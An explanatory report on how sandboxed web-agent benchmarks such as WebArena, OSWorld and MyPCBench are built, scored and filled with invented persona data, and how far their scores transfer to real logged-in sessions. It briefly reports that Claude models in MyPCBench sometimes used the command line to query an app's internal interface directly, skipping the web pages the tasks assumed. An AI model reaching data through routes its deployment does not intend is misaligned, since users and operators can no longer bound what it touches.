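# Sandboxed web-agent benchmarks and their fabricated data: how far results transfer to real authenticated sessions

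## What sandboxed web-agent benchmarks are and what it means for a result to transfer

A web agent is an AI model combined with software that lets it read web pages and click, type and navigate to carry out a task for a user, such as comparing flights or cancelling a subscription. A computer-use agent operates a whole desktop with mouse and keyboard actions, usually working from screenshots. Researchers and developers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent completed each one. Many benchmarks are sandboxed, meaning the tasks run in an isolated environment that the evaluator can reset and that doesn't affect outside services. WebArena, for websites, and OSWorld, for desktops, are widely used examples. The websites in a sandbox are usually replicas (working copies or imitations of real sites), and evaluators invent the accounts,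 messages and orders that fill them.

Users want agents to work on live public sites, logged in to the users' own accounts. Vendors build for this use. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, a notice about closing the company's Atlas browser in August 2026, lists account login support among the agent features moving into ChatGPT. Transfer is the degree to which a result from one setting, here the sandbox, holds in another, here the user's own session.

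### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle. It observes a page, chooses an action, sees the result and repeats. Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *WebSP-Eval*, a benchmark of security and privacy tasks on websites, write this cycle out in notation. At step $t$, browser-automation software captures an observation $o_t$. This can be a screenshot, the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page, or the simplified version of that tree that browsers produce for screen readers. The model then receives a context made up of the user's instruction $P$, everything it has seen and done so far, and the new observation:

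$$c_t = (P, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The model $M$ uses $c_t$ to produce an action, $a_t = M(c_t)$, for example a click on a button marked "Add". The software performs the action in the environment $E$, which yields the next observation, $o_{t+1} = E(o_t, a_t)$. The cycle ends when the model issues a stop action or reaches a maximum number of steps.

The last formula simplifies a good deal. The page that appears after a click depends not only on the visible page but also on records the agent has not opened and, on a live site, on stock levels, other customers and the operator's recent changes. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set on one invented person's computer, allows for this by using a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the agent sees only part of the true state.

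In commercial products, the model acts on the browser through a separate application. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, its documentation for developers building on Claude, describes how the developer's application receives the model's request (say, a left click at a given pixel position), performs the action and returns the result. The model may also request several actions at once, which the application runs in order, stopping if one fails. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes essentially the same loop. A benchmark score always applies to a model running in a particular harness, the software that supplies the model's observations, tools, prompt and step limit.

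### Authenticated sessions

An authenticated session is a period in which a site recognises the browser as a particular logged-in user and shows that user's data. The web's basic protocol treats every request separately, so the site has to connect each request, such as one for the order history, with the user who logged in earlier. Sites usually do this with a cookie, a small piece of data that the server sends after checking the password. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to each later request, and the server looks up the identifier in it and returns that user's page.

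In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) defines the session as whatever the browser holds, including cookies, that leads a site to accept the agent's requests as the user's own. An agent working in that browser therefore needs no password. A copied cookie can give the same access to anyone who holds it, which is why OpenAI told people leaving Atlas to handle exported cookie and session files as sensitive data. Atlas also had a "logged out mode", described in OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, in which the agent used no existing cookies and did not enter any of the user's accounts without specific approval.

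The cookie only identifies the user, while the site's server stores the orders, messages and settings. Deleting the cookies therefore logs the browser out, but it does not unsend an email or restore a privacy setting. If one test run switches off marketing messages, the next run starts with them already off, which changes the task. Ramesh and colleagues, who test on live sites, write that opening a new account for every run would solve this problem but does not scale, so they built a browser extension that first puts each setting into its required starting position. In a sandbox, the evaluator also controls the server and can restore the seeded state (the fixed starting contents) at any time. Jang and colleagues save a snapshot of their entire virtual computer after it first starts up and reload that snapshot before each task.

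Sandboxed benchmarks differ in how the agent comes to be logged in. A sample task in *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a safety benchmark, supplies saved browser state so that the agent starts out signed in to GitLab, a code-hosting program. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can wait for an event and then respond, uses sites built for a single, already authenticated visitor. Some tasks in *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of 153 replica sites, require the agent to log in through the site's own interface. Of these logged-in tests, only the WebHarbor tasks include the login itself.

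### Why evaluators use sandboxes

Researchers use sandboxes mainly to make results repeatable. Tasks written for live sites go out of date as the sites change. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark expired within a year, and *WebHarbor* found that 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a live-site benchmark from 2024, were out of date. Even on the same day, two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a revision of WebVoyager, lists geographic location, time of execution and temporary changes on the server. Live sites also use bot detection to recognise automated visitors and challenge or block them, and *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark built from successive versions of websites, expects it to become more restrictive.

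A failure on a live site is hard to interpret because the agent may have made a mistake, or the site may have blocked it or left out information it needed. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) is designed to separate these causes. Unlike most benchmarks, it compares online shops on a fixed task. A sandbox removes much of the ambiguity by giving every agent the same site in the same condition. Resetting the site repeatedly also makes it practical to train agents by trial and error.

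Another reason is that actions on a live site have consequences. If an agent orders dinner, someone has to pay for it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly solve this problem in *ClawBench*. A person first completes each task by hand and identifies the final network request, which would place the order or submit the application. When an agent later sends that request, the test software records and blocks it before it reaches the site. The method works only where blocking one request is enough to contain the damage, so they left out tasks such as open-ended changes to account settings.

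Privacy is another reason to use fabricated data. Evaluators record screenshots and network traffic to score a run, and they often publish the recordings so that others can check the scoring. Recordings from a real mailbox would expose the owner and everyone who had written to the owner. Zhang and colleagues therefore use an invented person even though their sites are live.

Many sites' terms of service also restrict automated access, and there is little published guidance on this. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to respect website policies and avoid high volumes of automated traffic, and they state that their materials are not meant for getting around access controls or terms of service. Evaluators who host the site themselves avoid most of this problem.

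Sandboxes give up some realism. *WebHarbor* describes reconstructing a whole commercial site as impractical, so it copies only the pages, data and functions that its tasks require. An agent that leaves the expected route may find that the page or function it tries to use is missing. *WAREX* (2025) addresses a different omission by adding faults to existing benchmarks. Sandboxes run on a stable network with a perfectly working site, while real users meet delays, half-loaded pages and server errors.

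### Copied or live, logged out or logged in, fabricated or real

A sandboxed test and a user's own session can differ in three ways: the site may be a copy or live, the browser logged out or logged in, and the user's data fabricated or real. These can vary independently, though people often conflate them when discussing "real-world" testing.

| Site | Session | User's data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
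| Copied | Logged out | None needed | The roughly two-thirds of tasks in *WebHarbor* that need no login |
| Copied | Logged in | Fabricated | MyPCBench, by Jang and colleagues |
| Live | Logged out | None needed | WebVoyager |
| Live | Starts logged out; the agent registers or logs in where needed | Fabricated | ClawBench, by Zhang and colleagues |
| Live | Logged in | Test accounts | The account tasks in WebSP-Eval, by Ramesh and colleagues |
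| Live | Logged in | Real | A person using an agent in their own accounts |

WebVoyager tests agents on live websites, but its tasks involve no login or personal data. Its agents look things up on public pages, in what Ramesh and colleagues call stateless, unauthenticated sessions. A good score is evidence that an agent can cope with real pages, but little evidence that it can find the right message among two thousand. Nothing in MyPCBench is live, but the agent works across 17 logged-in applications that hold a consistent history for one persona, the fictional person whose accounts the data describe.

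Jang and colleagues argue that live-web evaluations avoid sites that require a login or variable personal information. That holds for much of the field. WebSP-Eval and ClawBench are exceptions, but they too leave out the hardest accounts. For WebSP-Eval, Ramesh and colleagues discarded sites that demand a second authentication step, along with banking and other categories that require real identity details. For ClawBench, Zhang and colleagues filtered out tasks with mandatory phone codes or government ID checks. Even benchmarks that use live, logged-in sessions therefore cover only sites that accept a test account.

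The boundaries between these categories are also not sharp. WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, runs on the real, unmodified ServiceNow business platform, but the instances used for testing are not public websites. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a critique of how researchers test computer-use agents, notes that these hosted instances lack a dependable reset. Replica sites, in turn, often contain real product photographs, so "fabricated" here refers only to the user's own records.

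### Four claims of transfer

"The benchmark transfers" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

The most demanding claim is that an agent will succeed as often on live sites as in the sandbox. The success rate is the share of tasks that the verifier, the program or judge model that decides whether the agent completed a task, marks as completed. If $T$ is the set of tasks and $\text{Score}(t)$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then

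$$S = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \text{Score}(t)$$

and the score gap is the sandbox rate minus the live rate:

$$G = S_{\text{sandbox}} - S_{\text{live}}$$

A gap of 30 percentage points means the agent completed 30 more tasks per hundred in the sandbox than live. An evaluator can attribute that gap to the setting only if everything else is kept the same. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that scores depend on the harness, environment, evaluator and computing budget as well as on the model. If the live test also has harder tasks or a stricter verifier, $G$ includes the effects of those differences.

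With an intermediate test, an evaluator can split the gap. Suppose an agent attempts matching tasks, always logged in, on a copied site with fabricated data, on the live site with a test account, and on the live site with a real account. Then

$$G = (S_{\text{copy, fabricated}} - S_{\text{live, fabricated}}) + (S_{\text{live, fabricated}} - S_{\text{live, real}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the site, and the second is the effect of the data. Comparing a copy of the site with a test account on the live site measures only the effect of the site, however realistic the live site is.

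A weaker claim is that the sandbox puts agents in the right order. This is often enough for somebody who only has to choose between agents. The standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the $n$ agents by score in each setting, let $d_i$ be the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks and, provided there are no ties, calculate

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for identical orders and -1 for exactly reversed ones. Here is an invented example with five agents and 100 tasks in each setting:

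| Agent | Sandbox rate | Live rate | Gap (points) | Sandbox rank | Live rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 45% | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 72% | 41% | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 65% | 30% | 35 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 51% | 22% | 29 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 40% | 15% | 25 | 5 | 5 |

Every score falls, by 31 points on average, but the ranking doesn't change, so every $d_i$ is zero and $\rho = 1$. Sandbox scores can therefore be used to tell which of these agents is better, but not to predict how often they will succeed.

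If agent A had completed 40 live tasks instead of 45, A and B would change places, the sum of the squared differences would be 2, and $\rho$ would be $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The correlation would still be high, but the top agent in the sandbox would no longer be the top agent on the live tasks. A and B would differ by only one live task, though, which could easily be chance. The measure is also coarse when there are few agents. With three agents and no ties, $\rho$ can only be 1, 0.5, -0.5 or -1, and two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking one time in six.

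When a benchmark changes version, Zhu and colleagues recommend running the same agents on both versions and looking at score shifts, rank correlations and rank reversals together. The same method suits comparing a copy of a site with the live one. They think controlled and live tests complement each other and that neither can replace the other.

A different claim about transfer is that skills an agent learns by training in a copy also work on live sites. *WebHarbor*, for instance, trains a small model in its replicas and then tests it on live-web benchmarks. This kind of transfer is measured by the model's live success rate after training minus its live success rate before. An agent can gain a lot from training in the copy and still score far lower live than in the copy, so a large $G$ does not refute this claim, and a successful training run does not show that $G$ is small.

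The last claim is that an agent that behaves safely in the sandbox will also behave safely in a real account. Researchers often test instead whether weaknesses found in the sandbox also appear on live sites. *SecureWebArena* (2025), a security benchmark, includes a small check of this on Amazon and Wikipedia. A weakness that appears in both places is a real problem, but finding one doesn't show whether the agent would resist on live sites the attacks it resisted in the sandbox. A user who hands over a logged-in account is relying on the agent to resist those attacks too.

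## How WebArena, OSWorld and later benchmarks are built and scored

REAL, WebArena-Pro and OSWorld 2.0 build on WebArena or OSWorld, and each changes something that matters for how far results transfer, such as where a site stores its data or which tasks the evaluators keep.

### WebArena

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) reviewed about 200 examples from their own browser histories and chose four kinds of website for *WebArena*, namely shops, forums, code-hosting sites and content management systems. They installed open-source software for each. The shop runs on Magento, the forum on a Reddit-like program called Postmill, and the code-hosting site on GitLab. The content management system is the administration side of Magento, where a shop owner edits products and looks up customers. The environment also includes a map of the northeastern United States, an offline copy of Wikipedia, user manuals,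 a calculator and a scratchpad.

Much of WebArena's public content is real. The shop lists about 90,000 products with descriptions, prices and reviews from actual online stores. The forum holds 127,390 posts sampled from Reddit, and the GitLab site has 300 repositories, from popular projects to small personal ones. The store-management site contains only the sample data from Magento's official guide. Zhou and colleagues created a shop customer with more than 35 orders over two years, but used an existing active user on the forum and GitLab.

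The agent starts out logged in to all of these accounts because the test software loads a saved cookie into the browser. The instructions for the first agents also mentioned a page listing every username and password, so an agent that did need to log in could look them up.

Each site runs in a Docker container, a package that holds the site's code and database. To reset the site, the evaluator deletes the container and starts a new one from the original, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Zhou and colleagues note that many tasks only read information, so the evaluator doesn't need to reset the site after every task. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) warn in *WebArena-Pro* that if an agent changes something during one task and nobody resets the site, the change carries over to the next.

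WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which are sentences with blanks to fill in. "Create a {site1} account identical to my {site2} one" becomes several tasks when the annotator fills in different site names. The tasks are therefore less varied than their number suggests, although versions of one template can differ in difficulty. For example, copying one named GitLab project takes a few clicks, but copying all of Facebook's projects takes many more.

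The way WebArena scores a task depends on what the user wants. If the user wants an answer, a program compares the agent's answer with a reference in one of three ways:

- An exact match, for example for the name of the customer with the most cancellations.
- A search for required text, such as a customer's name and email address, in any wording.
- A judgement by GPT-4 on whether two answers mean the same thing, for example when a travel time could be "2h58min" or "2 hours 58 minutes". Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 39.

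If the user wants the agent to reach a page or change something, a short program checks the site for the expected content by querying the database, calling the site's API or reading part of a page. Some tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, and the correct response is "N/A".

One task on the forum is to post a question about "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent receives this instruction and the current page, usually as a list of numbered elements. It replies with commands such as a click on element 1582. It has to find the New York forum, open the form for a new post, write the question and submit it, all within 30 actions. When the agent stops, the scoring program finds the address of the user's latest post, opens it and reads its text. The verdict is the product of two conditions, each worth 1 if true and 0 if false:

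$$r = [\text{address contains "/f/nyc"}] \times [\text{text contains "a car in NYC"}]$$

The program checks only these two conditions, not the steps the agent took, so any sensible approach can pass. However, a post saying "I bought a car in NYC" would also satisfy both conditions, while a good question about needing "a car in New York" would fail.

### OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on a whole computer instead of a set of websites. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and involve a web browser, an email program, office software, an image editor, a media player and a code editor. About a quarter need more than one application. Nine computer science students spent around 1,800 hours collecting tasks from forums, tutorials and their own experience, preparing the files and writing the checks.

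The computer is a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. The evaluator can save its complete state as a snapshot and restore it at any time. A separate snapshot for each task would take up gigabytes, so Xie and colleagues combine a shared snapshot with a setup script for each task. The script downloads files, opens programs and arranges windows so that the agent begins partway through somebody's work, as it often would in real use.

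In one task, the agent must delete the cookies that Amazon has stored in Chrome. The evaluator's software reads the task's configuration file, restores the snapshot, runs the setup script and opens a channel for inspecting Chrome later. The agent receives a screenshot, a text description of the elements on the screen, or both. It replies with a line of Python code that operates the mouse or keyboard, such as `click(300, 540)` to click at that position on the screen. The run ends when the agent issues the command DONE or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments.

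A function called a getter then fetches the browser's cookies from the virtual machine, and the agent passes if an evaluator function finds that Amazon's are gone. As described, this check would also pass an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser, even though that would log the user out of every other site.

OSWorld has 134 different evaluator functions because a spreadsheet, a photograph and a browser setting all need different checks. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, often because a user on a forum had asked about a feature that doesn't exist. The agent passes these by issuing the command FAIL.

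Some OSWorld tasks depend on the live internet. When the right answer changes over time, such as a researcher's citation count, the scoring code looks up the current value. Eight tasks use Google Drive, and XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, warns on the *OSWorld* website that IP address changes or other network problems can make their setup fail. The lab lets evaluators skip them and run the other 361. Those eight are among the tasks most like a user's own session, because they depend on a live service that stores a user's files.

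### REAL: replicas that keep their data in the browser

WebArena's shop resembles Amazon only as much as most shops do. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) instead uses close imitations of 11 commercial sites, including Amazon, Gmail, Airbnb, Uber and LinkedIn, and has 112 tasks. The copies have names such as Omnizon and GoMail, and their makers host them publicly, so evaluators don't have to run them themselves.

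Garg and colleagues fixed the prices, availability, messages and date so that an agent sees the same site every time, and they filled gaps with AI-generated data. The agent is already logged in and faces no CAPTCHAs. An evaluator can still add some difficulty through settings in the URL, for example by slowing the site down or making the search for a driver fail.

Unusually, REAL keeps an agent's changes in the browser's local storage rather than on a server. Visiting a special address clears this storage and undoes all the agent's changes. This makes resetting easy, but it also means that nobody else can buy the last item or reply to a message while the agent is working.

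It also makes scoring easy. In one task, the agent must book the place where the user last stayed in London, if its rating is high enough, and send the host a message mentioning the earlier visit. When the agent finishes, the test software compares the local storage from before and after the task, and the booking must match the expected values exactly. For tasks that ask for information, a language model grades the answer against written criteria. If a task requires both an action and an answer, the agent must pass both checks.

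### WebArena-Pro: more applications and harder tasks

Kerboua and colleagues extend the WebArena approach to 20 applications and 300 tasks. They adapted nine of the applications from open-source software and built the other 11 with help from AI. Each works broadly like a familiar service, such as Slack, Figma or Spotify, without reproducing all of its features. About a third of the tasks need more than one application, and 79 involve audio or video.

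The test software starts fresh containers before each task, so changes from one task don't carry over to the next, as they could in WebArena. It also logs in through the login page before handing the browser to the agent. Every application contains invented documents, messages, tickets or other records, and at least one persona with an account.

Each task has its own success criteria. In one task, the agent has to create a file about a client meeting in an application for storing and sharing files. The agent must have looked at the relevant chat history and typed the right file name. The file must also exist at the end and state that the meeting has moved to next Thursday. The agent passes only if it meets all four criteria.

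Where possible, a program checks the application's database or the agent's answer. When the expected result is unambiguous, such as an exact name, the outcome of this check is final. Otherwise, if the program doesn't find the expected result, a second program searches the agent's actions for patterns, and a language model makes the final decision. In a test on 300 runs, the language model agreed with human graders on 89.5% of individual criteria.

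Kerboua and colleagues also filter their tasks by difficulty. They run an AI agent once on each proposed task and discard the tasks it solves. People then check that the remaining tasks are possible. A task that the agent would solve with probability $p$ survives the difficulty filter with probability $1-p$, so a task that it solves nine times out of ten has a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

Removing easy tasks is useful for comparing strong agents, because a task that every agent solves doesn't help rank them. But it makes the success rate a poor guide to how often an agent would succeed at everyday requests, many of which are easy. The choice of tasks can have a large effect. With a basic harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 77.0% of the time on WebArena-Pro's separate development set of 100 easier tasks, but only 29.3% of the time on the 300 test tasks.

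### OSWorld 2.0: long tasks and a changing environment

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, replaces short tasks with 108 long ones. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. The tasks use desktop programs and 31 self-hosted websites, including replicas of email, banking and team chat services. Trained annotators devised about 90% of the tasks. The developers also tried having a language model propose tasks, but found it tended to combine unrelated steps and unrealistic files.

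In one task, the agent files an expenses claim in an old-fashioned company portal. It reads the company's instructions, finds receipts in the user's email and matches them to charges in a bank account. The portal requires employee details that the user hasn't given, so the agent has to find them in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should submit. Some of the evidence is also inconsistent, and the agent should ask the user about it before sending the claim.

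This works only if the records fit together, so each task has a stateful user profile in which names, dates, amounts and past messages agree across applications. A language model plays the user and answers questions using only the facts the developers gave it. The test software can also deliver emails or chat messages partway through a task, but only ten of the 108 tasks change in this way. Only six test whether the agent knows when to ask for help.

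OSWorld 2.0 checks an average of about 27 points per task once the agent has finished. Most are automatic tests of files and records, while a language model decides checks worth 11.5% of the total score. The results come in two forms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the share of tasks completed in full, whereas many AI companies report the partial score, which gives credit for unfinished work. If $c_j$ is 1 when the agent passes checkpoint $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the checkpoint's weight, the two scores for a task are

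$$\text{Complete} = \prod_j c_j \qquad\qquad \text{Partial} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

An agent's average partial score can be much higher than its rate of completing whole tasks. Suppose a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and an agent has a 95% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its average partial score would be 95%, but it would complete the whole task about 25% of the time, since $0.95^{27} \approx 0.25$. The completion rate is more relevant to someone who wants an expenses claim filed correctly.

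### What each design leaves out

All five benchmarks omit parts of ordinary use:

| Benchmark | Login | Bot detection | Other users | Changing content | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Skipped with a saved cookie | None | Old posts and reviews, but nobody responds | Fixed, apart from the agent's own changes | A handful of sites; the shopper has just over 35 orders |
| OSWorld | Rarely relevant, as most tasks use local programs | Not tested deliberately | None active | Mostly fixed, with a few live values | Short tasks, with a median of about two minutes for a person |
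| REAL | Already done | Removed | None possible, as changes stay in one browser | Data and date fixed; optional delays and errors | 11 sites with only the main functions |
| WebArena-Pro | Done by the test software | None | Invented records, but nobody responds | Reset before each task | 20 sites; at most 50 browser actions per task |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Not among the ten difficulties it tests | Avoided by hosting the sites | Scripted messages and a simulated user | Changes partway through ten tasks | 31 sites, with tasks that can take hours |

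The developers left out bot detection on purpose. Zhou and colleagues wanted to avoid CAPTCHAs because they would make comparisons between agents unfair, and *OSWorld 2.0* gives blocking by live sites as one reason for building replicas. This is reasonable for measuring the model's ability, but a high score doesn't show whether a real site would let the agent in.

None of the five benchmarks tests whether an agent can handle an unscripted conversation with another person. In a real account, an agent might email a colleague, get an unexpected reply and have to change its plan. OSWorld 2.0 comes closest to this, but it uses messages written in advance.

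### Scores from 2023 to late 2026

Early agents completed far fewer tasks than people did. In the original WebArena experiments, the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample. Small changes to the prompt affected the agent's score. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it stopped on more than half of the possible tasks, and its score fell to 11.70%. On OSWorld in 2024, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks, compared with about 72% for students who hadn't used the software before.

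*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026), which tests a defence against malicious web content, reports a more recent WebArena result. A simple agent without the defence completed 55.12% of tasks, averaged over Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test used 400 tasks, only about half of the benchmark, and more specialised agents may do better.

OSWorld scores are now close to the ceiling. Current results mostly use OSWorld-Verified, a revised version described in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). In June 2026, a table in R&D World (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%. By August, the official results reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) put Fable 5 at 86.0% and a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%. These scores are well above the students' 72%, but the students worked on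 the original version of the tasks, and Fable 5 had up to 100 steps instead of the original 15.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest in Garg and colleagues' own 2025 tests on REAL, at 41.07%. Models have improved so much since then that we can infer little about current agents from this score.

WebArena-Pro appeared in November 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code share first place at 62.3%. Both harnesses let the model run commands and write files as well as use the browser. The harness makes a large difference to scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 29.3% in the basic harness to 48.0% in OpenCode, another coding tool. Tasks that span several applications are harder, and the Codex agent completed 52.1% of them compared with 67.2% of single-application tasks.

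Claude Opus 4.8 was the best agent on OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. It completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. On the tasks it failed to complete, it passed about 43% of the checks by weight. In the developers' analysis by task length, no model completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI reported 72.6% when it announced GPT-6 Astra, which took about 40 minutes per task. That is a partial score, so comparing it with the original 20.6% would greatly exaggerate the improvement. The browser company Steel.dev keeps a leaderboard that separates the two kinds of score and notes how each developer ran the test. The highest score listed there comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

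| Model | Who ran the test | Completed | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark developers | 20.6% | 54.8% | Original June version |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark | 31.4% | 68.3% | 500 steps |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | August version, Meta's own harness |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not listed | 72.6% | Only the offline tasks of the August version |
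| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | August version with modified tasks and grading |

Taken at face value, Anthropic's figure means the share of tasks completed has roughly doubled since June, though some of that increase may come from the changes to the tasks and grading. Snorkel AI's result, a rise of about 11 percentage points, is probably a safer comparison with the original score. In late November, the leaderboard had no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which are newer and stronger than any model in the table.

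## How benchmark accounts and personal data are fabricated

OSWorld 2.0 has a separate fictional user profile for each task. MyPCBench instead sets all 184 tasks on one person's computer, which is entirely invented.

### MyPCBench: one person, 17 apps

Jang and colleagues built their personal data around Michael Scott, who manages the Scranton, Pennsylvania, branch of a paper company in the American sitcom *The Office*. They describe him in a single structured text file with 16 main sections. Many hold ordinary facts, such as his salary, contacts, regular bills, tax details and trips, but a few exist only for testing. One of these lists contradictions that the developers planted to see whether agents check every source.

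A Python program turns this file into a working computer. It runs routines called seeders, each of which writes one kind of data. One seeder fills the databases of 17 web apps, which imitate services such as Gmail, Chase and DoorDash. Others write the mailbox, the calendar, the browser history and the documents in Michael's home folder, and create the cookies that keep him logged in to every app. The apps' databases end up with about 42,000 rows in 226 tables, including 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and 402 food-delivery orders.

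The program is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. The seeders vary the details using random numbers generated from a starting value, which the program derives from the persona's name and the seeder's name. By default, the program dates Michael's records relative to the day someone builds the environment so that they look recent, which means the dates can differ between builds. An evaluator who sets a fixed date instead gets identical files on any machine.

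Records agree across apps because every seeder reads the same description of an event. For Michael's trip to Philadelphia, the seeders write all of the following:

| Where | What an agent can find |
|---|---|
| Replica of Airbnb | A booking |
| Replica of Chase | Two charges |
| Replica of Google Calendar | A block of time |
| Replica of Delta | Two boarding passes |
| Replica of Gmail | Three emails in a travel folder |
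| Replica of WhatsApp | Messages that mention the trip |
| Firefox | Past browsing about a hotel, the Radisson Blu Warwick |

An agent that needs to know when Michael is away can start from any of these records and check it against the others. If a language model had written each app's data separately, the dates and prices could easily conflict, and a question about the cost of the trip might have no right answer. The apps also stay consistent while the agent works, so when it orders food, a charge appears at the bank and a confirmation arrives by email.

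Michael's history is much more detailed than the replica sites. The Amazon replica sells 90 products, compared with about 90,000 in WebArena's shop, and the LinkedIn replica lists 18 jobs. Finding one of his old emails is therefore closer to the real task than choosing something for him to buy.

Unlike in real life, all the data also sit on the computer the agent is using. In the main tests, agents had a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard, and the Claude models sometimes requested records directly from an app's internal interface instead of opening the page. A real bank's server would normally refuse such a request unless it came with the user's session cookie. The shortcut didn't clearly help. Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 52.9% of the tasks in which it used the command line and 69.0% of the others, but it also used the command line more on harder tasks.

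### MyPCBench's tasks and results

The tasks come from real requests. Jang and colleagues read 2,749 anonymised and paraphrased examples from an online community for OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. They discarded near-duplicates, requests that needed other apps, and requests that no virtual machine could support, such as phoning the user's mother. They then replaced the people, restaurants and dates in the remaining requests with ones from Michael's life.

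In one task, the agent must find out what Michael usually tips on food deliveries. No app stores the answer, so the agent has to open enough past orders to work out his habit. A language model grades the agent's actions and screenshots against three to 13 criteria per task. A task counts as fully solved only if the agent meets all of them.

In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.6 came first, fully solving 55.4% of the tasks. Its success rate fell from 66% on tasks that used a single app to 36% on tasks that used seven or more. GPT-5.5 solved only 4.5% of the tasks with seven or more apps. There are just 22 of these tasks, so Claude Opus 4.6 solved eight and GPT-5.5 solved one. Tasks with more apps also take longer, so the drop doesn't show that combining personal records is the difficult part.

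The reasons for failure suggest that persistence mattered more. Jang and colleagues sorted 884 failures on individual criteria by six models into five kinds. In 354 cases the agent stopped too early, and in 323 it never opened an app that the task required. It made up a fact about Michael, instead of looking it up, in only 31 cases.

Newer models score higher, but the figures are hard to compare. Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results as of July, ranks Claude Opus 4.8 first. That result comes from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a paper on a computer-use model by Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a project that measures how fast and cheaply agents work, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues tested the more recent GPT-6 Astra on 38 of the tasks.

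| Model | Fully solved | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% | Jang and colleagues, original paper |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 85.1% | Yutori, official results in July |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 54.1% | Jang and colleagues, original paper |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.1% | 83.6% | Yutori, official results in July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 85.3% | Yutori, official results in July |
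| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.0% | 88.8% | *Qwen-CUA*; up to 200 steps and no command line |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 93.6% | Aggarwal and colleagues; 38 tasks, highest of four reasoning settings |

GPT-5.5 gained almost 16 points between the paper and the July results under the same model name, and Yutori gives no reason. The average number of steps for Claude Opus 4.6 is the same in both, which suggests that someone regraded the old runs. The average for GPT-5.5 changed, so that model was probably run again.

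GPT-6 Astra's 93.6% is a partial score, so it is best compared with Claude Opus 4.8's 88.8%, not its 62.0%. Aggarwal and colleagues chose their 38 tasks so that agents' scores and ranking would stay close to those on the full benchmark. The newest agents therefore probably meet most of the criteria in Michael's accounts, but the share of tasks they complete in full is unknown.

### SentinelBench and AppWorld: many people instead of one

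For SentinelBench, Maldaner and colleagues first used generative models to invent 100 people and 201 organisations, including companies, bands and news outlets, all shared across ten apps. A model then received one person's profile at a time and wrote emails, posts or playlists to match it.

The agent works for one of these people, Chris Taylor, a 29-year-old product associate in San Francisco. Chris has a separate sub-profile for some of the apps. On the replica of Google Scholar, Chris is a PhD candidate with 1,569 citations. Someone could be both, but the combination is odd, and a developer could easily miss it among 100 generated people. The accounts are also small. The email app contains 260 messages, about a ninth as many as Michael's mailbox.

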